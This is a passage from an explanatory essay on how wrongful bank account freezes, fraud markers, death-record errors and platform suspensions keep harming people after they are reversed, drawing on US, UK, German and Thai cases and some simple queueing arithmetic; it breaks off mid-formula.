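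Kuang Ting Chong's case shows how much trouble even a short freeze could cause. He said in a court declaration that he lost $1,000 to an ATM thief in July 2020. The bank investigated and told him on 2 September that his $1,000 credit was permanent. On 28 September it froze his account. Six days later it lifted the freeze, but the same day it took back the $1,000, which pushed his balance below zero. His next benefit payments went towards paying off the negative balance. He got the $1,000 back in December, after he had sued. A log of account freezes would list his as a six-day freeze that the bank had successfully reversed, although he was short of money for about two months.

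Other freezes lasted much longer. On 30 December 2020, a store declined Candace Koole's card, and she had to leave her groceries behind. She found out that someone had withdrawn $8,760 from her account over nine days. She reported the theft, and the bank froze the account the same day. She could not use it again until 5 April 2021, so she was without it on the first of January, February, March and April.

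The bank often told customers about a freeze late or not at all. Prompt notice would at least have let them ask a landlord for more time before a rent payment bounced. The bank's letters rejecting Californians' claims did not mention that it had also frozen their accounts. Lindsay McClure learned of her freeze on 20 December, when a drive-through declined her card, but the bank's letter about it was dated 1 February.

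### Why mass errors take longer to fix

A mistaken freeze lasts until someone reviews it, so its length depends on how many accounts are waiting for review. Suppose a bank's staff can clear 1,000 accounts a day. If a faulty rule freezes 1,000 innocent customers one morning, all of them regain access by the next day, and few will miss a bill. If it freezes 30,000, the average wait is about 15 days and the longest is 30.

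If *N* customers' accounts are frozen and *m* are released each day, the customers together spend about *N*²/2*m* days without their money. At the same release rate, thirty times as many errors therefore cause 900 times as much waiting. The harm can grow even faster than the waiting, because the customers who wait longest are the most likely to still be without their money when a second rent payment is due.

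Because of a fault, Bank of America failed to freeze the accounts that its filter flagged between 4 October and 2 December 2020. When it discovered the problem, it froze most of them on or about 17 December. Three of the nine lead plaintiffs in the class action lost access that day, two weeks before January rent was due.

Most Californians whose accounts were frozen needed the state employment department's help to get the freeze lifted, but the department was already overwhelmed. In July 2020 it had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 calls per employee. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, roughly the department's rate that August, a caller would have needed 69 attempts for an even chance of getting through. Each failed attempt also adds to the next day's calls. The bank had met with the department dozens of times that summer but did not mention that it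 was about to start freezing accounts.

From September to December 2020, callers to the bank waited over an hour on average to reach the team that handled claims, compared with an average wait of 75 seconds in a 2020 survey of 214 call centers. Azuri Moon said in his declaration that he spent about eleven hours on the phone over four days just to report a theft.

In March 2021 the bank switched from freezes to blocks, which were easier to clear, but customers could use the faster process only if they knew about it. Koole, Moon and a third plaintiff, Vanessa Rivera, learned of the change only from documents in their lawsuit. They stayed locked out for another 18 to 33 days.

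A hundred clerks make different mistakes on different days, but an AI agent that misreads one pattern can freeze the accounts of every customer who fits it within minutes. Those customers will all call at about the same time, and the resulting queue will delay the release of their accounts. An operator who estimates the harm from a false positive using ordinary weeks, when releases are quick, will greatly underestimate the harm in a week when the agent makes such a mistake.

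### Paying for the frozen time

The CFPB ordered Bank of America to compensate the affected cardholders in three parts:

- The bank had to repay the disputed transfers that it had wrongly refused to cover.
- It had to pay each of them a lump sum for the financial harm that came from the time the account stayed frozen or blocked.
- Anyone who had lost more than the lump sum could send evidence to an independent administrator and ask for an individual review.

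Combining a lump sum with individual review is sensible, because the bank's records show how long each freeze lasted but not whether the customer missed her rent. The bank can pay the lump sum without asking anyone for receipts, and the individual review can cover evictions and repossessions. But the worst-hit customers have to do the most work, since someone who lost her home has to find the paperwork after moving out. The bank was still reviewing cases in October 2024, more than three years after it stopped using the filter.

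The CFPB barred Bank of America from making customers give up their right to sue in return for the money, and many had already sued. In 2021 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ordered the bank to stop freezing accounts based on the filter. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that being denied benefits would make it hard for many people to feed their families and keep their homes, and he called the harm "irreparable", although the freezes could be reversed. The ruling is weaker evidence than a contested finding because the two sides drafted it together, but that also means the bank helped to write that description of the harm.

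In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California allowed the case to proceed as a class action with five classes of cardholders. The plaintiffs first needed ways to calculate damages for the whole group. Their expert proposed two ways to value the time cardholders spent without their money, and the court accepted only one.

The accepted method is to charge interest on the withheld money for as long as the customer went without it. The expert used two rates: 10%, which California applies to court judgments, and 20%, to reflect credit card rates. The bank disputed the rates but not the method.

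The rejected method was meant to estimate customers' actual losses by adding up the cost of borrowing elsewhere and the late and overdraft fees of a "typical consumer". The expert thought cardholders had probably turned to credit cards and paid bills late. The court found he had no evidence that most of them, or even any of them, had done so.

The judge had a point, since the shutdown study found that people cope with missing money in very different ways. But the accepted method captures only the part of the loss that grows at a steady rate. It would give the tenant $10 or $20 for a freeze that cost her $120. McClure had $229.31 in her account when the bank froze it for 55 days, and 10% interest on that balance comes to about $3.50. The freeze also kept three or four benefit payments of about $660 each out of her account.

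To value time spent on hold, the expert multiplied the excess wait by the minimum wage. The bank objected that lost time does not count as damage and that people's time is worth different amounts. The court accepted the method as workable. At this stage it was deciding only whether a method could apply to everyone, so a jury could still award less, or nothing.

The bank also argued that it had already paid the customers back. The law on electronic transfers sometimes allows triple damages, and the court held that it must triple the damages before subtracting any repayment, so a late repayment doesn't wipe out the claim. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses a $1,000 claim and pays it a year later. If triple damages apply, the customer is still owed $3,000 minus $1,000, or $2,000. Subtracting the payment first would leave nothing to triple.

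Bank of America's main defence is that it faced "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history", a phrase quoted in American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. By January 2021, California's auditor had put fraudulent claims at nearly $10.4 billion. The bank says that no fraud strategy can catch only criminals and that it had to balance protecting honest customers against stopping thieves.

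That is a good argument for checking claims more strictly, and perhaps for restricting some accounts, but not for using a test that every ATM claim failed or for sending innocent customers to an office whose staff could not answer the phone. The bank could probably have introduced blocks in September 2020 instead of March 2021.

In June 2026 the bank asked the court to break up several of the classes, arguing that new evidence of benefits fraud made a class trial impossible (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*). The class definitions already exclude people the bank has identified as fraudsters under its compensation plan, but the bank says other fraudsters remain in them.

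On 18 August 2026 Judge Gonzalo Curiel rejected most of Bank of America's request to decide the case without a trial. More than 100,000 Californians can now seek triple and punitive damages, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card* (2026). The judge found "genuine issues of fact" about whether the bank had acted with malice or oppression, the plaintiffs' lawyers report in Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026). This means a jury could reasonably decide that question either way. A similar suit by Nevada cardholders is going ahead on most of its claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

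### Wells Fargo's two-week freezes

The Wells Fargo case involved about ten times as many people and predated the pandemic. From at least 2011 until October 2016, an automated system flagged accounts with suspicious deposits for employees to review. The CFPB found in a December 2022 consent order that when the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. More than one million customers lost access to their money, for at least two weeks on average. Wells Fargo, like Bank of America, accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

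The employees did not prevent the harm, because they froze the whole account. A suspicious $400 check is a reason to hold $400, but freezing the rest of the money also stops the rent payment, even when the employee is right about the check. The CFPB did not publish how many of the deposits were fraudulent, so the order does not show how many of the million freezes were false positives. Some customers had probably deposited a bad check in good faith.

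Wells Fargo ended these cases by closing the accounts and returning the money, rather than by formally reversing the freezes. The customers then had to find another bank, give their employers new account details and set up every automatic payment again, with another risk of missing a bill at each step.

The bank agreed to pay customers over $160 million, with at least $150 for each customer who qualified for compensation. The minimum would cover the tenant's fees and leave $30 to compensate her for two weeks of worry. The same payment would exceed the losses of a customer with no bills due, but would cover very little of the loss for one whose car was taken.

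The same order shows how large that gap could be. The CFPB required fixed payments of $4,000, plus repossession costs and other losses, for wrongful repossessions, a separate problem in Wells Fargo's car-loan business. A customer whose car was repossessed because of a freeze could have lost just as much, but the minimum payment for a freeze was $150.

The CFPB also required Wells Fargo to use a narrower restriction than blocking the whole account, such as a hold on the suspicious deposit, whenever that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank had already changed its practice, and it could still block a whole account where the risk justified it. Under its own terms, the order expired no later than 20 December 2025, so this specific duty has lapsed, though Wells Fargo remains subject to the general US ban on unfair practices.

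## Fraud markers and credit records that outlast the correction

Unfreezing an account corrects only the bank's own records. Suppose the tenant's bank had also filed a fraud marker against her in a shared database when it froze her account. On day 3 a second bank, where she keeps some savings, finds the marker, copies it into its own file and closes her account. On day 8 a card company turns down her application, and its software lowers the score it keeps on her. On day 14 an employee at the first bank clears the flag, unfreezes the account and does nothing else.

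| What exists on day 14 | Who holds it | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The original flag | Her bank | The employee clears it |
| The fraud marker | The shared database | Her bank asks the database to delete it |
| A copy of the marker | The second bank | The second bank learns of the deletion and updates its file |
| A closed savings account | The second bank | The second bank decides to take her back |
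| A lower score | The card company | The company recalculates the score without the marker |

Deleting the marker would stop more firms from finding it. But the second bank made its copy on day 3 and has little reason to recheck a customer who has left. The card company may hold only a number that the marker helped to produce. If each of the four outside entries had an independent 90% chance of being corrected, the chance that all four would be corrected would be about 66%.

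### When a late payment becomes a credit mark

A freeze can damage a customer's credit even if the bank reports nothing, because it can make her late in paying someone else. US lenders can charge a late fee within days, but the standard format in which they report to credit bureaus treats an account as current until a payment is 30 days overdue. If a freeze lasts *T* days, a bill comes due on day *d*, and the customer takes *g* days after the release to catch up, then

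days late = *T* − *d* + *g*.

The tenant's rent came due on day 1 of a 14-day freeze, so the earliest she could pay it was 13 days late. If it had been a loan payment, she would have had another 16 days to pay before the lender could report it, because lenders by convention wait until a payment is 30 days late. A short freeze therefore often costs a fee but leaves no credit mark. A customer who was already 20 days behind, however, would reach the 30-day threshold after ten days of freeze. Landlords don't have to follow the lenders' convention, and the tenant's landlord reported her immediately.

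A longer freeze can make a payment late enough to report. Candace Koole, one of the Bank of America plaintiffs, could not use her account for 96 days. A card payment due on 1 January would have been 94 days late if she had no other money to pay it with. A clean credit file is still poor evidence that a freeze did not harm a customer. In the seven-week version of the tenant's story, the lender took her car when her loan payment was 29 days late, one day before it could report the payment as late.

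If a bank mistakenly freezes an account and the customer misses a loan payment as a result, the lender's report of the late payment is still accurate after the bank admits its mistake, and correction rights mostly cover inaccurate information. ChexSystems (2025), a US company that collects reports on closed bank accounts, tells consumers in its sample report that whoever supplied an accurate entry doesn't have to remove it, even after the customer pays.

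A German regional appeal court ruled that SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, must delete the record of an unpaid debt as soon as the debtor pays. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that ruling, according to heise online's *Credit data storage*. The tenant's best option is probably to ask the lender or landlord to withdraw the report, which they can choose to do even if it is accurate. A letter from her bank admitting its mistake would support her request.

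### Markers that the bank files itself

The bank can also harm a customer directly by recording them as a suspected fraudster. In the UK, the main database for this belongs to Cifas, a non-profit fraud-prevention body with nearly 800 member organisations. Members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), and more than 220,000 in the first half of this year, according to its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Most involve identity fraud, where the person whose details appear may be the victim. But over 106,000 of the 2025 cases, up 43% in a year, were for "misuse of facility", a category that includes customers suspected of receiving stolen money. If 1% of those filings were mistakes, they would affect more than a thousand people a year.

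A marker for suspected fraud can stay on the Cifas database for six years. Members may check the database when someone applies for a product or a job. Cifas' *Information for Consumers* tells them not to reject an applicant merely because a record comes up. They must first investigate whether the applicant's personal details are correct. This should help somebody who has been confused with another person. It does much less for a customer whom a bank has wrongly accused of fraud, because her details are correct. Members make their own decisions, but Which? reported that many are likely to turn away anyone with a marker.

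Ms A, an anonymous customer of the app-based bank Monzo, lost her accounts at other firms after Monzo filed a Cifas marker against her. In April 2024 another bank told Monzo, correctly, that £1,825 paid into her account came from fraud. Monzo asked her about the money and found her replies suspicious. She then told Monzo that she had lost her phone and feared someone was trying to get into her accounts. Monzo didn't believe her, closed her account and filed the marker. She found out about the marker after other firms had closed her accounts and she couldn't open new ones.

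In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5971166* (2026), Monzo removed a customer's fraud marker after seven months. It had noticed that someone had been using a phone from another country while trying to change her PIN and switch off facial recognition. Monzo accepted that it would never have filed the marker if it had paid proper attention to her email about the phone. The ombudsman told Monzo to pay her £500, twice its first offer.

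The ombudsman gave no weight to the credit applications that other firms had rejected during those months, because nobody has a right to credit. This surely understates the harm the marker did to her, since markers are meant to make lenders more wary, though it is fair to the lenders, who might have refused her anyway. It can also be hard to prove that a marker caused a loss. Another customer wanted £20,000 after TSB filed a marker by mistake and his business lost a credit line. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5765382*, the ombudsman could not definitively link the lost credit to the marker and left TSB's offer at £1,000.

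### Getting a marker removed

The customer first has to find the marker. Her credit report won't show it, because Cifas says that credit reports include only the markers that protect victims. The credit reference agencies still hold Cifas data on people suspected of fraud, and Experian's *Data retention* and Equifax's *Data Retention Summary* both give a retention period of six years. To see her marker, she has to ask Cifas for her data, which is free. The reply can take a month, though Cifas aims for ten working days.

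Next she complains to the firm that filed the marker. Under the rules in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers*, the firm has 15 working days to give its final answer or say that it needs longer, which extends the deadline to 35 days. If the firm refuses, she can ask Cifas for an independent review or take the firm to the ombudsman, who will check whether it had reasonable grounds and evidence that was "clear, relevant and rigorous". The ombudsman can't hear a complaint against Cifas. An ombudsman also can't order a shorter marker as a compromise, because the only question is whether the firm met the standard for filing, as the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4547547* explains in the case of a 16-year-old who had lied to his bank.

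Removing a marker clears it from only one database, and most Cifas members use at least one other. Santander reported a customer, Mr S, to Cifas in 2020, when he was about 18. Cifas later changed how long it keeps some records, and his marker was removed early. He still had trouble opening accounts. A separate entry was due to stay in National Hunter, another fraud database, for six years. In *DRN-5827642*, the Financial Ombudsman Service found that Santander had been right to report him, so this was not a false positive. An innocent customer with entries in both databases would have the same problem after one was removed, and might not think to check the other.

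In the United States, a bank that turns someone down because of a report must name the company that supplied it. According to the CFPB's *Why was I denied a checking account?*, the customer can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which both the reporting company and the bank that supplied the information must investigate. ChexSystems, one such reporting company, keeps its entries for five years, though the law would let it keep most negative information for seven.

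### Who has to tell the others

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bank that discovers it has reported false information to a credit reporting agency must promptly send that agency a correction. If the customer disputes the entry through the agency and the bank finds it was wrong, the bank must also send the correction to every other nationwide agency to which it reported the entry.

The customer is mostly responsible for making sure that firms that have already read the report learn of the correction. She can ask the reporting company to notify those that received it in the past six months, or in the past two years if they were employers, but she has to name them. A bank that closed her account eight months ago won't be notified. Banks also have a duty to make the initial correction without being asked, but customers can't sue over a failure to do so because only regulators can enforce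 that duty.

Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in its own version, instead requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell every recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The organisation must also tell the person who the recipients are if she asks. Notifying recipients shouldn't usually be hard for a fraud database. When Cifas answers a request for personal data, it may include a list of the organisations that have searched for that person, so it evidently keeps records of them.

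But Article 19 only requires that recipients be notified of the correction, not that the second bank reopen the tenant's savings account or the card company reconsider her application. The recipients' own duty to keep accurate data doesn't require them to change a record that says "we closed this account on day 3", because that record is accurate.

A credit entry can remain on file long after the company that reported it has ordered its deletion. The Bundesgerichtshof's January ruling, *Haftung bei Verstoß gegen die Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), concerned a woman who disagreed with her mobile-phone company about whether she had validly cancelled a contract. On 16 September 2019 the company reported her to SCHUFA, which it had no right to do while the debt was in dispute. Eleven days later it ordered the deletion of the entry. The entry did not fully disappear until July 2021 at the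 earliest, more than 21 months after that order. In the meantime, her bank temporarily halted a loan.

She asked for €6,000 and got €500. The Bundesgerichtshof let that amount stand, but held that the lower court had been wrong to consider deterrence, because damages under the GDPR exist only to compensate. The €500 covered the harm to her reputation and her loss of control over the data. She hadn't claimed for any money she lost because of the halted loan, so the award didn't cover it.

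The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VI ZR 67/23* (May 2025) concerned a man who said that a debt collector had reported him to SCHUFA too early. SCHUFA deleted the entry after four months. According to him, his bank still refused to restore his credit cards, continued to score him as a poor risk, and gave a bad report to a second card company, which then cancelled his card too. The lower court had dismissed his claim, partly because he might have had other cards. The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back, holding that the damage to his credit standing was itself a harm if his account was true, which the lower court still had to decide. His account shows how a deleted entry could survive in a bank's own score and spread from there to other companies.

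### Alerts that nobody read

American courts treat a false record very differently if someone else has seen it. TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, sold businesses an extra check that compared each customer's name with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so thousands of people matched by coincidence.

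Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan in February 2011. After he had agreed a price, a salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy the car in her own name. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, but the copy it sent him left out the terrorist-list alert. TransUnion then sent a separate letter about the alert, and he cancelled a trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert from his file.

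Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts. A jury awarded each of them about $7,300, most of it to punish TransUnion, and an appeals court cut that to about $4,900. But in the seven months the case covered, TransUnion had sent misleading reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only those 1,853 could seek damages in federal court for the careless matching. The Court compared the other 6,332 alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

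The ruling decides who can sue, not how much harm was done, but the line it draws also seems roughly right for judging whether an action can be undone. It is close to one of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration, that no outsider has seen the changed state. If an agent files a mistaken marker at noon and withdraws it at 12:05, before anyone has searched for the customer, it has probably undone the action, but after the first search it can't be sure.

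Alerts held on file often get sent out before long, though. TransUnion sent out alerts on 23% of the class in seven months. If the rest went out at the same rate, nearly 60% of the class would have had an alert sent out within two years, and 89% within the five years that ChexSystems keeps its entries. These estimates may be too high for the general population, because some class members may have requested their files while applying for credit. An alert may harm someone looking for an apartment within a week, but may never harm someone who doesn't apply for anything.

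### People recorded as dead

Records that wrongly list someone as dead are a good test of how far an error persists when the truth is obvious, because nobody can dispute that a person standing at the counter is alive. Most fraud cases leave some room to argue that the customer was guilty.

The US Social Security Administration records about 8,000 living people as dead each year and shares the data with other agencies, banks and credit bureaus, according to the Social Security Advisory Board. Banks then close these people's accounts, and the government stops their benefits. City Desk's *When government thinks you're dead it upends lives* (2025) reported that many also lose their credit history and so fail the checks for a job or an apartment. The error can also reach doctors. Michigan Public's *Social Security Data Errors Can Turn People Into The Living Dead* (2016) described a Boston doctor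 who went to renew a patient's prescription and found a notice that the man had died, three days before his appointment.

Harm can continue after the central record is corrected. Judy Rivers took years to recover after Social Security fixed its mistake of listing her as dead, DeKornfeld (2018) reported, because banks and card companies don't always use the latest version of the death list. A firm that only adds new names to its old copy will miss any removals. Rivers once paid with a debit card at a Walmart, and the store called the police to report identity theft. She now keeps her birth certificate in her car, along with a certified letter from Social Security stating that she is alive.

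The official remedy is a letter. Social Security issues an "Erroneous Death Case" notice, which the person can show to banks, employers and credit agencies, according to WSB-TV. This leaves the victim to present the correction by hand, although the agency sent out the error electronically. CBS News Philadelphia's *Philadelphia woman spends months fixing Social Security error that declared her dead* reports that Renee Williams lost access to her bank accounts, health insurance and retirement benefits, and was still sorting it out more than six months later.

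The SSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration’s Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026) found that staff who corrected these records sometimes failed to note why they had removed a death entry. A correction without a recorded reason is harder to defend if a bank with an old copy later asks which version is right.

### What changes when a mark disappears

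In *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (2020), Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured the effects of a bad credit mark by studying what happens when it expires. They used the fact that US credit bureaus remove one type of personal bankruptcy after seven years and another after ten. When the seven-year flags came off, credit scores rose sharply and people borrowed more on credit cards and mortgages. Employment and earnings didn't change, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects.

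In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (2018), Bos, Breza and Liberman studied a change in Sweden's rules on how long past defaults stayed visible. An extra year of visibility reduced employment by about 3 percentage points and wage earnings by about $1,000. The loss of credit was only about a quarter as large as the loss of earnings.

A lingering mark reliably makes borrowing harder, but may or may not make it harder to get a job. This could be because employers who have plenty of other information about an applicant may not care much about an old bankruptcy. The American null result is not reassuring about fraud markers, because they accuse a person of dishonesty and some employers check them directly. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4368028*, a customer said he had been turned down for jobs because of a marker that a lender had filed by mistake, though this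 is one man's account.

These studies also concern marks that were true, which matters for policy because deleting true information has a downside. Musto, in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004), found that lenders gave former bankrupts more credit once the flag had gone, and that these borrowers later fell behind more often than their full histories would have predicted. Removing a false fraud marker involves no such trade-off, since lenders lose only information they should not have relied on. The studies probably also understate the harm a fresh marker does, because they measure the effect of marks that were already years old when they were removed, whereas the tenant would be looking for a new bank in the first month.

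## Lost trust and lost business after access returns

Suppose the tenant's bank unfreezes her account, repays her $120 and gets every bad record about her deleted. She might still, sensibly, move some of her savings to another bank in case the account is frozen again. Her landlord might still prefer a tenant whose rent has never bounced. A colleague whose own account has always worked might hear the story and start keeping cash at home.

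The bank bears most of the cost when the customer moves her money, but she bears most of it when the landlord looks for another tenant. The bank has nothing to reverse for the colleague because it never did anything to his account. The number of people like him depends on how many hear about the bank's mistakes, not on how many mistakes it makes.

### Customers after a mistake

A wrongly declined card payment is the mildest version of the problem. The shop can lose the sale, because the customer often gives up on the purchase. The bank that issued the card loses its fee, which *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* puts at 1.75% of each transaction. The paper, which used data from the Spanish bank BBVA, adds that declines may drive customers away. But its cost estimate adds up payment amounts, so it doesn't include what customers did afterwards.

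The omission could easily matter more than the fee. Suppose a customer spends $10,000 a year on her card, and the bank wrongly declines a $100 purchase. The bank loses a $1.75 fee. If she is annoyed enough to use a different card for a year, it loses $175. If one wrongly declined customer in a hundred reacts this way, the bank's average loss per mistake doubles.

The "one in a hundred" figure is invented, so it deserves little weight. Real estimates often come from companies with something to sell. For example, the BBVA paper cites a blog post by Riskified, a fraud-prevention vendor, for the other costs to shops. A bank could make its own estimate by comparing the later spending of customers it wrongly declined with that of similar customers whose payments went through.

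A bank can also reduce the harm from false declines, including harm it hasn't measured, by making fewer of them. The more precise model in the BBVA paper flagged far fewer legitimate payments while still catching 89% of fraud.

The *service recovery paradox* is a theory in marketing research that a customer whose problem a company handles well can end up happier than one who never had a problem. On this view, a bank that quickly unfreezes an account, apologises and adds a $50 credit might leave the customer happier than if it had never frozen the account.

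*Service Recovery Paradox*, a 2007 meta-analysis by de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, found that customers' satisfaction rose on average after a company recovered well from a service failure. But it found no significant effect on whether they intended to buy again, what they told other people, or the company's image. A customer can therefore be pleased with how her bank treated her and still move her savings.

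The paradox also seems unlikely to apply to account freezes. Much of the research concerned services such as hotels and restaurants, where a free dessert can more than make up for a late meal. A bank that freezes a customer's account treats her as a possible criminal, perhaps while her rent is due. The theory also requires a good recovery, which callers who spent over an hour on hold to Bank of America did not get. At best, it describes the customer who received the apology, not her landlord or her colleague, who received none.

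### Sellers after relisting

A relisted seller may not get its old place in the search results back. Suppose a shop sells 40 kettles a day through a marketplace that wrongly removes it for 14 days. It misses 560 sales. When it returns, it appears on the third page of search results instead of the first, sells half as many kettles as before, and climbs back steadily over 60 days. That costs it another 600 sales, more than the delisting itself. In general,

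lost sales = *S* · *T* + ½ · *d* · *S* · *R*

where *S* is normal daily sales, *T* the days off the platform, *d* the fraction of sales missing on the first day back and *R* the number of days until sales recover.

The shop also pays to store kettles it can't sell, and it either keeps paying a packer who has nothing to pack or lets him go and trains someone new later. For seasonal goods, the date matters as much as it did for the tenant's rent, because a shop selling Christmas lights gains little from being relisted in January.

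Even a hold on the money from past sales can put staff wages at risk. In one complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, the owner of a company that sold through Amazon said he needed the withheld funds for salaries and taxes. He said the company had paid its value-added tax in full, to both the tax office and Amazon, and still could not get the money. An investigator did not uphold the complaint, so the hold may not have been a mistake, but wages would also come due during a mistaken hold.

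There is little evidence of how slow recovery is in practice, and most of it is indirect. Some comes from freelancers who went offline for reasons other than suspension. In *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (2026), Mehedi Hasan Limon explained that, as he understood it, the freelance marketplace Fiverr may treat a seller as having left after a long absence and push their ranking "far down". A wrongful suspension is also a long absence, and unless the platform excludes that period from its ranking calculations, the seller could return to a much worse position.

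This explanation is a freelancer's theory about an algorithm he can't see. Participants described 36 ranking drops or account restrictions and blamed 27 of them on opaque platform rules rather than a particular event. A seller who doesn't know why her ranking fell can't prove that a suspension caused it, and she may never connect the two.

*Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) studied sellers on Evolution, an illegal online market that suddenly shut down. Among sellers who later started again elsewhere, the most common rating range before the closure was 99.5 or above. A month afterwards, it was 93 to 93.5, which put sellers in that range in the bottom 15%. The displaced sellers' estimated sales fell, while those of sellers already established on Agora, a rival market, were unaffected. Both groups' sales then grew at about the same rate, which suggests that the displaced sellers did not quickly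 catch up.

A wrongly delisted kettle shop should do better than this if it gets its old reviews back. Ratings probably also matter more in a market where a cheated buyer can't go to court. But the study supports relisting a seller with its full history. A new account with the same products would be a much poorer remedy.

Direct measurements after reinstatement are rare, and the closest one concerns what people write. *I'll be back* (2021) compared tweets from restored Twitter accounts before and after their suspensions and found similar levels of disgust and similar overall sentiment. This comparison does not show whether the users' audiences and customers came back.

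### How often platforms change their minds

Far more data exist on how often platforms reverse their decisions, because the EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge decisions about their content and accounts. Over two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

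Marketplaces reverse their decisions much more often than that. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Amazon fully or partly reversed its decision in 67.1% of about 427,000 complaints, and the fashion retailer SHEIN did so in 93.5% of about 515,000. YouTube did so in only 9.6%.

These reversal rates don't show how often platforms make mistakes, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Many complaints to a marketplace probably concern one product rather than a whole shop. A high rate may be a good sign, since a platform that never admits a mistake would have a rate of zero. Still, Amazon alone reversed nearly 290,000 decisions in six months, and each one appears in the statistics as corrected, whether the seller lost an afternoon of sales or the whole Christmas season.

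Independent review is much slower. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes with social media platforms, took an average of 65 days to reach a decision across all types of dispute, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Suspension from a platform can cut off an important source of income. If the kettle shop's delisting had lasted 65 days, the shop would have missed 2,600 sales before its recovery began.

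Most people who appealed a suspension to the centre never had the content of their case reviewed. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the content it needed for a decision in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those. When a platform sends nothing, the centre can rule for the user by default, but its rulings don't bind the platform, and it often doesn't learn whether the platform restored the account.

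Default rulings also explain why users appear to win so often. Maynard calculates that these outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the disputes they decided. At Appeals Centre Europe, the figure was about 88% with default rulings included, but 59% among cases that someone had reviewed. A suspended seller who expects an 85.5% chance of winning may therefore be disappointed.

### Workers after deactivation

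Ride-hailing and delivery apps can end a worker's access as suddenly as a marketplace removes a shop. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), on gig workers in India, describes one-line notices of a "policy violation" without evidence, and appeals hidden several taps deep in the app. It proposes a notice that names the rule, shows the evidence and puts an appeal button on the same screen. In its mock-up, the evidence is a selfie that failed an identity check at 14:22 on a particular order. A worker who sees the photo can explain, for example, that she had cut her hair, instead of having to guess what she is accused of.

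Some laws now require platforms to pay workers for wrongful suspensions as well as to offer an appeal. *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool that helps staff at a drivers' union estimate the wages a deactivated driver lost. Lost wages are a sensible place to start because the driver's past earnings are on record. But the calculation would usually stop on the day she gets back into the app. If she missed a car payment while suspended, or the app offers her fewer trips when she returns, those losses are additional. How often cleared drivers get back to their old earnings is still unknown, though the platforms have the data to find out.

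### Thailand, September 2025

In September 2025, fear of account freezes in Thailand spread well beyond the people whose accounts were frozen. Police and banks were trying to recover money from online scams by tracing it through *mule accounts*, which criminals use to move stolen funds. Victims took about 20 hours on average to realise what had happened and report it, a central bank official said in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). By then the thieves had often moved the money on or spent it, so the authorities targeted every account it had reached, including those of shopkeepers who had sold something to a thief.

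Thai banks suspended about 10,000 accounts between 7 and 11 September. Officials said this was not a significant increase, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). That weekend, though, complaints filled social media, and people queued at cash machines across the country.

Thai Newsroom's *merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025) repeated several alarming stories from a Facebook page, apparently without checking them. In one, a customer lost access twice over a transfer of 860 baht, or about $26, because the police ordered a second freeze after a bank branch had lifted the first. In another, a merchant needed almost two months and 20 kilograms of documents to get her account back, and spent tens of thousands of baht on printing and on meetings with officials.

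Some people also saw a negative balance in their banking apps, and those who had already heard about the freezes had good reason to be frightened. The Phuket News reported that one cause was that the police sometimes ordered a bank to freeze more money than the account contained. Separately, a technical fault on 1 September left some accounts showing outdated balances. The banks fixed it a day later, and the central bank told them to compensate the customers affected.

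Thai shops that had never had a problem with account freezes began to refuse digital payments. An electronics seller quoted in The Phuket News' *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (2025) stopped taking QR code payments because "We can't know which customer is genuine or not". A chicken-rice restaurant did the same until further notice. A durian and seafood vendor could hardly follow them, because she received 70–80% of her sales by bank transfer. She said that a freeze would leave her unable to buy stock and that her business would collapse.

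Vendors at Siriwattana Market in Chiang Mai kept accepting QR payments despite the risk of having their accounts frozen, according to Chiang Mai Citylife's *Vendors continue using QR Payments despite mule account freeze risks* (2025). One vendor was worried but said he would lose income if he turned away customers without cash. Another was less concerned because each of her sales was small.

Both reactions can make sense. A vendor does better by refusing transfers if

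*p* · *L* > *m*

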